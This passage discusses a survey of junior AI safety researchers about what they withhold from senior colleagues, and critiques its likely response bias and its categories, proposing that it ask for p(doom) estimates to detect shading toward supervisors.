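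In April 2026, James-Hartree (2026) tried to measure such silence in *“Prestige Tax”*, which invited interns, junior researchers and people with less than five years' experience at safety organizations such as METR and Redwood Research to fill in a four-minute form. James-Hartree asked what they withhold from senior colleagues, such as technical disagreements, basic questions or criticism of the organization, and why. The form also asked whether the problem is marginal or a main limit on their team's work. James-Hartree promised to keep responses anonymous and share the combined findings with the forum, but no results seem to be public.

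The invitation could bias the answers because it describes silence as probably a serious bottleneck in AI safety and cites a 2003 study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from supervisors. People who have felt silenced are more likely to respond, and respondents know which result the surveyor expects. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, which is running the survey, develops methods for improving discussion in research teams, so it would benefit from finding a problem. A high rate of reported silence wouldn't show that rank was the cause unless senior staff answered the same questions.

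The categories also leave out the views that matter most here. A junior researcher could tick "technical disagreement" whether she thinks the danger is smaller or larger than her supervisor does. The form could instead ask for her own p(doom), the number she would give in a team meeting, and her guess at her supervisor's number. If the number she would give in the meeting usually lay between the other two, juniors would be shading their estimates toward their bosses'. With four or five hundred replies, the surveyor could also see whether juniors shade their estimates up or down more often, but thirty replies would be too few for that and would mostly reflect who reads the forum.
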